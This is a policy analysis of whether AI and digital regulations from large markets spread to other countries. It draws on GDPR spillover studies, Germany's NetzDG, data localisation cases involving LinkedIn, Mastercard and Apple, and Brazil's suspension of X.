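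If the provider complies only formally in the small market, the regulator is certain to notice and exclude it. The provider would spend 10 on paperwork and still lose the 30, so it leaves. Even if a local version cost only 60, leaving would still be cheaper.

Ten such countries with ten different rules could lose the provider one after another. If they shared one rule, they would be worth 300 together, and the provider would make the change worldwide. The group needs at least six members, since five are worth exactly what the change costs. If the rule concerned outputs, the provider would instead make one version for the whole group, at a cost of 60, and change nothing elsewhere. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, thinks countries with similar interests may well form clubs to harmonise their rules, but expects high stakes and conflicting interests to get in the way.

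The results are sensitive to enforcement. If the chance of a penalty in the large market falls from 20 to 15 per cent, formal compliance costs 145 and becomes cheaper than the worldwide change. South Korea's maximum fine would add almost nothing to the cost of formal compliance, even if the fine were certain.

### Which parts of an AI system can differ by country

Divisibility varies a great deal between the layers of an AI system.

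**Training data and training methods** can hardly differ by country, at least in the main training run, because a second run means paying for most of the computing again. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020, and at the time of their forecast the computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on selected examples, is much cheaper, so a provider could give one country a more cautious variant of the same model. A rule that required training only on local data could backfire, because a provider that has already paid for separate versions has less reason to apply the host's other rules everywhere.

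**Security of model weights** is also hard to divide by country, in this case because a thief needs only one copy. If a provider improved security for its servers in Frankfurt but not in Oregon, Europeans would be no safer from a model stolen in Oregon. A rule therefore has to cover the weights wherever the provider keeps them. A rule that does this protects people in other countries too, even if only one host country requires it.

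**Dangerous-capability tests** produce knowledge that applies wherever the provider offers the same model. If a test done to comply with a European rule shows that a model helps with cyberattacks, the provider knows that the model can help with them in the United States too. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that companies may feel compelled to fix such a fault globally, particularly if a US court would conclude that they had good reason to know about it. The provider might still respond differently in different countries, delaying the launch in one and going ahead in another. Siegmann and Anderljung also speculate that some companies would separate their products so that a fault in the European one was not evidence against the others.

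**Output filters and product features** are easy to vary by location. The provider checks the user's account or internet address and applies the local setting, although a user with a virtual private network can get around the check. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this check to cost little as long as regulators accept a good-faith effort. If filtering depends on human reviewers, the provider has a reason to keep a rule local, because the wage bill grows with the number of users covered. One 2021 estimate put the number of Facebook's content moderators between 15,000 and 35,000.

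**Documents** are the easiest thing for a provider to vary from country to country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would share them worldwide anyway, since some customers would appreciate them and few would object. Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph expects companies to give other countries only the minimum.

These differences explain much of why Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether EU rules will spread. EU law requires both documents and measures built into the model. Christoph's argument applies to the documents and Iradukunda's to the built-in measures.

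### What the arithmetic leaves out

Besides adding engineering costs, a local version can damage a provider's reputation, because customers may resent being given the worse version. Bradford notes that some firms can't risk signalling that they look after Europeans better than everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Nestlé, which drew criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They think AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism, since the press likes to criticise them and their own employees have organised protests. This pressure probably works best on differences users can see, such as a missing warning label, rather than hidden ones, such as a skipped security review.

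The provider's home government can also change the calculation by threatening the host. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to reform of the EU's digital rules. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) goes further and says the EU adopted the package under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. It is hard to tell how much this pressure mattered, because some European companies and governments also wanted lighter rules. Either way, a provider can spend money on changing the rule, an option the model omits. The threat of retaliation can also lower p, if a regulator decides that a fine isn't worth a trade dispute.

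Nobody knows p in advance, and it may be low even under a strict law if the regulator is slow. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98 per cent of the major privacy cases referred to Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. A provider that had seen this might reasonably risk complying only on paper, while a more cautious one might postpone its launch until the regulator clarified its expectations.

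Some providers will also look for a design that takes them outside the rule. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In the model's terms, avoision can cost less than complying and be less risky than breaking the rule, because a lawful design should not attract a fine. Yew and colleagues sort the methods by what a company is trying to escape.

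A company can try to escape the AI Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a firm might add a person who formally approves each output and then argue that the system is not autonomous. This may not reduce the risk, since people tend to defer to a machine's advice. The approach would not help the provider of a general-purpose model, because the Act defines such models by the breadth of what they can do. A more relevant option for a model provider is to avoid the EU market.

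A company can also claim an exemption, such as the Act's exemptions for open-source models and for models developed solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules.

A provider can also aim for a category with lighter obligations, for instance by keeping a model's training compute just below a threshold. In the EU, the Commission's power to designate models individually limits this tactic.

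A provider can do something similar by contract. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 barred customers from using it to help decide who gets credit, jobs or housing, all uses that the draft Act treated as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought providers might prefer such bans to meeting the high-risk rules. That could be a good outcome, but only if the provider enforces the ban.

Yew and colleagues' list consists mostly of predictions. They found little documented avoidance of the Act so far and relied on parallels from other industries. They cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some systems, which might lead a start-up to redesign its system but would matter little to a leading developer, for which the prospect of a delayed launch is probably a stronger motive.

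### Regulating the firms that use the models

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that a host country often doesn't need leverage over the developer, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Its authorities can instead fine deployers, the banks, hospitals and software firms that build on foreign models, without help from abroad because deployers are inside the country. There are many deployers, so no single one can easily outlast the regulator, and those that follow the rules have an interest in their competitors following them too. Deployers are also, in Bradford's terms, targets that cannot easily move away. A hospital, for example, has to stay near its patients, while a manufacturer might build its next factory in another country.

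Deployers can also pass regulatory pressure on to developers. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a firm that wants to use a general-purpose model to screen job applicants and makes compliance with the AI Act a term of its contract with the developer. The developer can charge extra for this, and both may gain, because fixing a model once is usually cheaper than having every customer work around its faults.

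Most governments already take this route. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, duties fall mainly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. The jurisdictions' prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The drawback, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that enforcement has to wait for harm. Waiting may be tolerable for an unfair loan decision, which a court can reverse, but much less so for a cyberattack on a power grid.

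Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk of a general-purpose model. A bank can check how a model treats loan applicants, but it cannot secure the developer's weights or retrain the model. Sometimes there is also no separate deployer to regulate. When someone in Nairobi opens ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the firm providing the service, so Kenya still needs leverage over a company in California.

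For those cases, Hacker and colleagues recommend that states form coalitions inside international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote regardless of market size. The AI Act gives such standards legal weight, because a company that follows the recognised ones is presumed to comply with the Act. A small country could then influence a rule, but it would still depend on the EU or another large market to make developers follow it.

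## Whether multinationals apply one standard everywhere

Privacy law is the best test of whether firms extend a strict country's rules to all their users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company erase it, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It generally does not cover an American company's dealings with American customers, so if those customers also gained protection, the law's effect extended beyond the people it covers.

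### What American websites promised

Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere in the spring of 2018, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter tested whether other companies had done the same, using weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. American visitors saw 357 of these policies, and the rest were aimed at Germans or Britons.

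In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, the American policies gained almost 20 per cent new text on average, far more than at any other time. Frankenreiter had coders check 150 of the American sites by hand against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018 the average site met 2.98 of the nine for its European customers and 1.23 for its American ones. Frankenreiter wrote in ProMarket that Google and Facebook "were outliers, not the norm". Fifty-eight of the 150 sites gave Europeans better terms, and only ten met more than half of the requirements for Americans, so the added text does not show a strong Brussels effect.

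Companies distinguished European users from others in several ways. Amazon changed its European policies and left its American policy unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but offered certain rights, including access and deletion, only to users in Europe. Airbnb told all its users in April 2018 that they could have their data erased, but in January 2019 it limited the offer to "certain jurisdictions".

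The study's main weakness is that Frankenreiter examined privacy policies and could not see what the websites did with people's data. Violating a privacy policy is illegal in both Europe and the United States, though, and the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed doubted that companies quietly gave Americans the rights their policies reserved for Europeans.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, are more optimistic about spillovers. They coded the privacy policies of 177 firms from before and after the GDPR and found that 75 per cent used the same policy for their American and European sites and that many had added GDPR-style terms to their American policies. The 75 per cent figure overstates how equally firms treat their customers, since a firm can have a single policy and still treat them differently, as Pinterest did. Like Frankenreiter, they examined only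 the wording of policies. Davis also acknowledges in *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

The two studies disagree more seriously about why some firms extend protection. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think cost explains much of it, because firms were more likely to offer Americans the terms that were cheap to honour. Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of treating customers differently matters much. If it did, small websites should be the most likely to apply one standard, since a second system burdens them more. But among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to treat everyone alike. The estimated chance was about 24 per cent for an online shop with 22 million monthly visits, 40 per cent for one with 113 million, and 81 per cent for a dating or adult site with 22 million. The share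 of visitors from the EU made no detectable difference.

Seventy sites are too few to make these percentages reliable, but the pattern makes sense. People who use a dating site care who sees their data, and a company as large as Facebook has reason to show American politicians that they don't need to pass their own privacy law. Cost can still matter in the way Marotta-Wurgler and Davis describe, because a company that wants to look generous will prefer concessions that cost it little.

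They also found that the strongest predictor of spillover was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues persuade the American office to take the law seriously. But the GDPR can also cover data that a company handles through an EU office even when the customer lives elsewhere, so some of this spillover may simply be compliance. If Marotta-Wurgler is right, an office with its own staff should do more for safety than the representative that the EU and South Korea require of foreign AI providers, because an outside law firm acting as representative is unlikely to persuade many people at the provider's headquarters.

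### What websites did

Changing how a website works takes engineering, unlike limiting a right to Europeans, which a company can do in half a sentence. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. About every two weeks, they counted the outside domains that each homepage contacted, for instance to load advertisements or measure traffic. Any such contact can pass on data about the visitor, and contacts that set a cookie, a small file that identifies the visitor's device, are designed to do so. The table shows the change they estimated when the GDPR took effect.

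| Website's location | Audience | GDPR applies | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the GDPR did not cover also cut their contact with outside domains, but by a little under a third as much as purely European sites did. This spillover was small and did not last. By November 2018 the uncovered sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use also returned to its old level, while covered sites kept theirs down. Cookie use then fell again on all sites in October, possibly because Apple's browser and Firefox had started blocking cookies.

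The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected websites for comparison, because the GDPR affected the whole web at once. Peukert and colleagues looked for other causes, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data that broke two months earlier, and found that requests to Facebook fell much more sharply after the GDPR than after the scandal. They had only six months of data after the law took effect.

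Most of the cuts came from less popular websites, whereas Frankenreiter found that large sites extended rights to Americans. These findings can both be true because a small website usually runs one version. When its owner removes an advertising tool, the tool disappears for every visitor, but the owner may never add new rights to the privacy policy. Some owners may also have removed tools because it was unclear in 2018 whether the law applied to them. Frankenreiter's method would have missed these removals.

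Technical practice can also differ by country. In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021) loaded 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from each of 18 countries and checked for cookie notices. The website's domain, such as .de or .fr, explained much of the variation in which sites showed a notice, while the visitor's location did not. This suggests that most sites applied one set of rules to all visitors, although a site can show the same notice in two countries and still track people differently.

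Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, measured the tracking itself and found much larger differences between countries. They visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and compared the 420 that loaded in all ten. Sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections for visitors from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 for visitors from the eight countries outside the EU. Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a cookie banner in every country and 97 showed none anywhere. Most of the others showed one in only two or three countries, nearly always including Germany and Spain, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a "Brussels shield" because EU law protects people in the EU and does much less for anyone else.

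The two crawls may not conflict. All of the globally popular sites have .com addresses, and Yu and colleagues note that .com sites were the exception in the earlier study because their notices did vary with the visitor's location. These are also the sites that most resemble a global AI service. The newer study is a snapshot, so it cannot prove that the GDPR caused the gap. It also cannot detect data that companies exchange directly between their servers.

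Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require consent before tracking, much as the EU does. Yu and colleagues found that many popular global websites with a consent system already working in Germany left it off in these five countries. The share of sites showing a banner was between 37 and 46 per cent in every country studied outside the EU, including those that let companies track people until they object, compared with 74 per cent in Germany. The researchers think enforcement explains much of the difference, since EU regulators have issued 833 fines for processing data without a proper legal basis, worth about €3 billion in total. A company that has already built a compliant version may therefore still not offer it in countries that require it but don't enforce the requirement.

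How much Europeans are protected from tracking depends partly on whether they accept cookies. *RegTrack* (2026) loaded websites from several places, including France, Germany, Ireland, Ohio and Mumbai, before and after accepting cookies. In Ohio, the average number of advertising and tracking domains rose only from 48.5 to 56.2 after acceptance, because most trackers had already loaded. The number in Europe was much lower before acceptance, but much of that difference disappeared afterwards. The domain counts don't show what data each domain collected, so they are a better indication of exposure than of harm.

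When the GDPR took effect, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked European readers, while USA Today gave them a stripped-down site without the usual tracking. Few people in Europe subscribe to a Chicago newspaper, so its owner lost little by leaving the European market. American readers gained nothing from either approach. Yu and colleagues compared only websites that loaded in all ten countries, so they would have missed publishers that blocked European readers. Their figures may therefore understate how often companies separate their markets.

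### Deleting a post everywhere or hiding it in one country

Social media platforms make a similar choice every time someone reports a post. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which passed in 2017 and carried penalties from January 2018, covered platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany. These platforms risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal hate speech promptly after a complaint, generally within 24 hours.

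*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) describes how platforms typically handled these complaints from Germany. They first checked the post against their own rules and could delete it worldwide if it broke them. If it did not, they checked it against the German criminal code and, if it was illegal, blocked it only in Germany.

How far a national law spreads through this process depends on how much it overlaps with the platform's own rules, which can change. Until October 2020, Facebook hid Holocaust-denial posts only in Germany and a few other countries where denial is a crime. It then banned them worldwide under its own terms, although German law had prohibited them all along. A single worldwide rulebook is simpler for moderators, and users cannot get round a deletion by pretending to be in another country. But a platform that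 deletes speech worldwide because one government forbids it will anger users in countries where that speech is legal.

To find out whether the German law worked, Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee. Software scored each tweet for "toxicity", roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The researchers compared users who had posted highly toxic tweets before the law with other users. After the law, the average toxicity of the first group's tweets fell relative to other users' by 19 per cent of the earlier average. For followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the fall was about 5 per cent.

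They also linked the law to a fall in violence, using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents across Germany. After the law, incidents fell more in places with more AfD Facebook followers per head, by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees, so the law probably reduced attacks by making them harder to organise. A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggested that the law prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year in Germany.

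A legal duty on foreign platforms seems to have reduced harm offline, which is encouraging for host countries. But the evidence is incomplete because Twitter supplied only tweets that were still online, so part of the fall in toxicity reflects deleted posts rather than better behaviour. Civil society groups interviewed for *New school speech regulation as a regulatory strategy against hate speech* thought the law had done little to reduce the hate speech people saw. Their scepticism was reasonable, since the law relied on users to complain and left recommendation algorithms alone, but people who deal with online hate every day might well not notice a 5 per cent fall. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, still conclude that the law had immediate effects, and they recommend clear and narrow rules to limit compliance costs.

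None of this shows whether people outside Germany benefited, because the main comparisons were between users and between places inside Germany. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko (2021), as Jiménez Durán and colleagues summarise it, compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, who share the language but not the law. It found that the Germans' posts became less toxic relative to the Austrians'. If Twitter had only cleaned up German-language posts for everyone, this gap should not have opened, so at least part of the effect was limited to Germany, either because Twitter moderated German accounts more strictly or because German users became more careful. The comparison cannot rule out a smaller improvement in Austria.

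The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, largely replaced the German law. Its effect on moderation outside the EU is hard to measure from official records. Platforms must send the Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a post, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. Entries list the European countries where a restriction applies, so a researcher using the database alone cannot tell whether the same post stayed visible in Kenya. Someone would have to look up the same posts from inside and outside the EU, as Yu and colleagues did with trackers. The Act also puts little pressure on platforms to remove content worldwide. When a national authority orders a platform to act against illegal content, Article 9 limits the order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary.

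### Products that are expensive to make twice

Separate versions usually cost more to make when the product is physical. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched the iPhone to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. Keeping the old port for other countries would have meant two sets of parts and accessories, and few customers would have paid extra for it. But companies still vary phones by country when they see a reason. From 2022, Apple sold iPhones without a physical SIM card tray in the United States but kept the tray in Europe.

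Cars are the classic example of companies applying one standard everywhere, but a weaker example than people assume. The usual story is that California set strict emission limits and carmakers built every American car to meet them because two production lines would have cost too much. Frankenreiter points out that David Vogel, the political scientist who popularised the term "California effect", described a different process. In Vogel's account, firms that had to meet the strict standard in one place lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, because they had already paid to comply and wanted their competitors to pay too.

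This second route could matter for AI because a provider that must run expensive safety tests for the EU might want its rivals to have to run them in the United States too. But the route would help people outside the EU only if their own governments passed a law.

### How far the evidence applies to AI models

A trained AI model is more like the charging port than the cookie banner. Training a second model is expensive, as the previous section explained, so a change to the model itself is likely to reach every market. Filters on what users can ask for or receive can differ by country, like the banner, and xAI has already restricted some of Grok's image functions only in certain countries. Providers can also vary access to the whole service by country. Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation around the world, cite Meta's delayed launch of its AI tools in the EU as an example.

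How far a safeguard spreads therefore depends partly on whether the provider builds it into the model or adds it separately. Suppose the EU requires a provider to stop its model from helping people write malware. The provider could retrain the model to refuse, which would protect everyone who uses it. Or it could add a filter that checks each request and switch it on only for European accounts. If the filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks legitimate programmers, the provider has a commercial reason to limit it to Europe. Websites faced the same trade-off with tracking, which earned them money wherever they could continue it. Most websites that showed banners selectively did so in just a few countries.

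Leading AI developers have some of the traits associated in the privacy studies with extending protections worldwide. They are large, politicians watch them closely, and business customers care how they handle risk. A provider might well prefer to say that it protects everyone equally, though this motive may fade if the political pressure does. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of geopolitics and economic sovereignty. That is a good reason to expect rules to differ between countries, but a weaker reason to expect models to differ, since a provider can comply with many of those rules through filters and documents.

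The privacy studies also suggest that it takes continued effort to keep applying a standard beyond the places that require it. Websites outside the GDPR's reach resumed their earlier practices within months, and Airbnb withdrew its worldwide offer in less than a year. AI providers replace their models often, and with each release they decide again which safeguards to keep and where to apply them.

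Smaller host countries should be wary of assuming that providers will extend EU safeguards to them without being required to. A provider that has built a safeguard for the EU can offer it in South Korea or Brazil at little extra cost, but many global websites could have extended their EU consent systems to other countries just as easily and did not. South Korea's fines are small and mostly deferred, so they give an AI provider little reason to act differently from those websites, although a safeguard built into the model itself would reach South Korean users anyway.

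Researchers could check much of this cheaply by sending the same requests to an AI service from accounts in several countries and comparing the answers. They would need to repeat each request many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Such a test would reveal local filters, but not whether the provider had improved its security or its internal testing. For those, outsiders depend largely on what the provider writes. Pinterest's privacy policy is a reason to read such documents closely, because all users saw the same text but only Europeans received all the rights.

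## Data localisation and local-presence rules

Besides written promises, some governments require a foreign company to keep its users' data, its computers or some of its staff inside the country, where local police and courts can reach them. One law often combines these requirements, but each gives the state a different power.

### Data, computers and people

A rule that keeps data in the country lets the authorities obtain it under their own law, without asking a foreign court for help. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, call such a rule "hard" if it forbids sending the data abroad, and "softer" if it only requires the company to keep a copy in the country. They cite a count of 144 restrictions in at least 62 countries by 2021, roughly double the number four years earlier.

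A rule about computing covers the machines that process the data, which officials can inspect or switch off. The country may also get a data centre and some jobs. The service might keep running during a dispute with the company's home government, but only if people in the country can operate it without help from headquarters.

A local-presence rule requires the company to employ or appoint someone in the country, but does not require it to move its data. An order served on that person can concern anything the company does, including decisions its managers make in California. A local representative is therefore potentially very useful to a safety regulator, and equally useful to a government that wants to silence its critics.

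### LinkedIn, Mastercard and Apple

Russia's localisation law, in effect since 1 September 2015, requires companies to store Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. LinkedIn was its first major test. According to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*, the court held that LinkedIn was targeting Russia because it had a Russian-language site with Russian advertisements. The court also concluded from a public internet register that all of LinkedIn's servers were in the United States, and found that the company collected data on people who had never signed up. LinkedIn reportedly ignored a warning from Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and sent nobody to the first hearing.

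Russia began blocking LinkedIn on 17 November 2016, when the site reportedly had more than six million Russian users (Richter, 2017, *Court bans access to LinkedIn*). LinkedIn's managers met officials in Moscow that December, but the talks failed. Fortune's *LinkedIn Can't Reach an Agreement With Russia* (2017) reports that Roskomnadzor said the company had refused to move Russian users' data to Russia, which the regulator took as a "lack of interest" in the Russian market.

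Roskomnadzor had picked out LinkedIn partly because of a data breach in 2012. But the law regulated where LinkedIn kept the data, and a badly protected server is as easy to hack in Moscow as in California. The block did nothing to protect the data LinkedIn already held. Microsoft, which took over LinkedIn that December, had passed a Roskomnadzor inspection under the same law earlier in the year, so compliance was possible. LinkedIn probably decided that Russia wasn't worth the cost.

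In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to start storing their data on Indian payments only in India. In its circular, *Storage of Payment System Data*, the bank said it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. It explained in answers to questions from companies that they may process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever comes first. They can still fetch the data from India later, for example to settle a customer's dispute. Companies need the bank's approval to share the data with foreign regulators.

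Mastercard missed the deadline by years. On 14 July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India (2021) barred it from taking on new debit, credit or prepaid customers in India, starting on 22 July, though existing cards kept working. The Reserve Bank of India (2022) lifted the bar in June 2022, citing "satisfactory compliance".

This sanction was better designed than Russia's because it limited the company's growth without cutting off existing users. An AI regulator could likewise bar a provider from opening new accounts while letting hospitals and firms that already use its service keep it.

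It is less clear whether Indian cardholders became safer. Companies also had to submit an audit of their data security and backups by an auditor listed by India's cybersecurity agency. This audit is the requirement most likely to have protected customers, and the bank could have demanded it without localisation.

Apple's case is the most worrying. A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 required Chinese companies to operate cloud services for customers in China and to store the data there. Apple lobbied against this and lost. At the end of February 2018, it moved its mainland customers' iCloud accounts, including their photos, messages and backups, to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a firm set up and funded by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple argued that closing iCloud in China would have left customers with less privacy and security, according to a Reuters report published by Arab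 News, *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018). Apple also risked its Chinese revenue, which Hackett (2021), in *Apple's unholy compromises in China*, puts at $55 billion, a fifth of its worldwide total.

Apple moved the encryption keys as well as the data, and moving the keys mattered more. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018) offers a simple test of who controls a key. If you drop your phone in a puddle and forget your password, and Apple can still help you recover your data, then Apple can read it, and so can anyone able to compel Apple. Apple could recover data this way from most of iCloud.

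While the keys were in the United States, Chinese police had to go through the American legal system. Apple received 176 Chinese requests between mid-2013 and mid-2017 and handed over no account content. Once the keys were in China, the police could use Chinese law, which lets them issue their own warrants. Apple said it alone would control the keys.

Hackett, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Chinese state employees handled the servers. China had also refused to let Apple protect the keys with its usual security modules, made by the French company Thales, so Apple built a substitute from old iPhone software and Apple TV hardware. The Times suspected that China found the Thales modules too hard to break into. Apple denied ever compromising its users' security and said its Chinese data centres had its most sophisticated protections.

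Apple's current *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* state that GCBD may have access to customers' data and may disclose it under applicable law. They also describe an optional setting that encrypts backups, photos and notes end to end, so that Apple cannot recover them. Customers who leave it off are more exposed to the police than in 2017, while those who turn it on may be better protected if the encryption works as described.

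### The effect on cybersecurity

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo made the most systematic attempt to assess how hard localisation affects a company's information security. They reviewed the literature and read about 200 comments that companies, trade groups and others sent to European privacy regulators in 2020, about a quarter of which raised localisation. They then examined how each control in ISO 27002, an international standard for managing information security, would be affected if personal data could not leave the country. They concluded that localisation would harm 13 of the 14 controls. The exception was physical security, because guards and locks are already local.

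A security team looks for intruders by comparing logs of who did what across the whole company. European law treats internet addresses and many device identifiers as personal data, so a hard localisation rule would prevent a team in the United States from seeing the European logs. The company could move the whole team to Europe, where data could flow in but not out, which Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call the "black hole effect". Moving the team would no longer work once India had the same rule, because no single place could lawfully hold both sets of logs.

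Localisation also weakens other security controls. A company can't keep its backup in another country, which is a serious problem if there is an earthquake or an invasion. It can't pass a difficult case to its best expert if that expert lives abroad. Customers in a small country may also lose access to foreign security firms that decide the market isn't worth a separate operation. In a companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*, Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024) examined the methods of attackers and defenders rather than how companies organise their security. They found, for example, that localisation can limit tests in which a company's own hackers try to break in across several countries.

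The count of 13 is less precise than it sounds because it records the direction of each effect but not its size. A minor nuisance in tracking staff training counts as much as losing sight of an intruder. Nobody compared breaches before and after a localisation law. Some entries are also debatable. The encryption entry rests on the argument that a company might have to monitor its own messages to prove that no data had left, which depends heavily on how a regulator enforces the rule. The analysis also covers only hard localisation. India's payment rule, which lets a company process data abroad and consult it later, would do less damage.

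Still, the logging argument is hard to answer. Attackers cross borders freely, and a defender who may not do so has a real handicap.

### Lawful oversight and foreign surveillance

Supporters of localisation can reply that a bank supervisor investigating a fraud shouldn't have to wait months for a foreign court. That is a strong argument where the data concerns local customers and the official has a limited, lawful purpose. But Amnesty International used the Reserve Bank's word, "unfettered", as a criticism when it warned that Chinese law gives the government "virtually unfettered access" to user data stored in the country. Local storage helps whoever governs the country, so users depend on its courts to restrain the police.

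The other reply concerns foreign spying. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo accept that many Europeans who want localisation genuinely fear such spying. They also quote the consultants Susan Lund and James Manyika, who cite cybersecurity experts as saying that a server's location makes no difference to hackers or government surveillance. That is roughly right about hackers but too strong about governments, since moving Apple's keys changed which country's police could demand them.

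A foreign government may still be able to obtain data stored in the host country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A host that wants to prevent this needs a local operator or encryption to which only the user has the key. China chose a local operator. According to Hackett, Apple's user agreement made GCBD the data's legal owner, which shields the data from American law. This probably benefits Chinese officials worried about American spies, but it leaves Chinese dissidents worse off.

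The effect of localisation rules also depends on the size of the market. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo think a market like China's can support several good data centres, so companies there can still keep separate backups. A small country may not be able to support even one good data centre.

### Brazil and X

In 2024 Brazil tested how much a state can achieve by requiring a foreign company to have a local representative. The social network X was resisting orders from Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes to block accounts under investigation for disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. In August X removed its representative from Brazil after de Moraes threatened her with arrest, DW reports. Elon Musk, X's owner, closed the office and said the service would continue without it. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), this broke a requirement of Brazil's civil code for foreign companies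 operating there.

De Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the platform, which had between 20 and 40 million users in Brazil. A panel of five judges upheld the suspension three days later. JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) reports that the court added a fine of 5 million reais a day when an update to X's app made the service reachable again in September. Anyone using a virtual private network to get round the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. De Moraes also froze the assets of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to ensure that the fines were paid.

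Musk gave way in late September, when X appointed a lawyer, Rachel Conceição, as its representative and told the court that it had blocked nine accounts. The suspension continued because X still owed fines. X paid about 28 million reais, roughly $5.2 million, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). The service began to return on 8 October, after more than five weeks. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* notes that X had by then complied with all of the judge's demands.

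A country with a large market can therefore make even a defiant foreign owner obey. The local representative seems to have contributed little to X's compliance. X gave in after losing its Brazilian users and some of its money, and the court could impose both losses without having anyone in Brazil to arrest. If anything, the threat against the first representative made things worse, because it led X to withdraw her.

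Brazil's orders to X concerned particular accounts, and X could comply without changing how it ran the platform. Brazil's success is therefore weak evidence that a country could force an AI company to retrain a model or secure its weights, which would cost far more than blocking nine accounts.

### Local staff in Turkey, India and Russia

Under Turkey's 2020 law, a foreign social network with more than a million daily users in the country must appoint a local representative and take steps to store Turkish users' data in Turkey. A company that doesn't appoint a representative faces fines, then a ban on advertising, and finally a cut of up to 90 per cent in its bandwidth, which would make the service almost unusable. Facebook agreed to appoint one in January 2021. Twitter agreed in March, two months after the regulator banned advertising on it, and the regulator never needed to cut bandwidth.

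India's 2021 internet rules require social media companies with more than five million registered users to employ a compliance officer, a contact for the police and a complaints officer, all living in India. The compliance officer can be personally liable if the company fails in its duties. A company that ignores the rules loses its legal protection from liability for what users post. Twitter delayed the appointments for months, and the government told a court that the company had lost this protection. Twitter had filled the positions by August 2021.

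A complaints officer in India can help someone get a private photograph taken down. But an employee who might be personally prosecuted has a strong reason to remove whatever the government dislikes, including a post that an Indian court would later find lawful.

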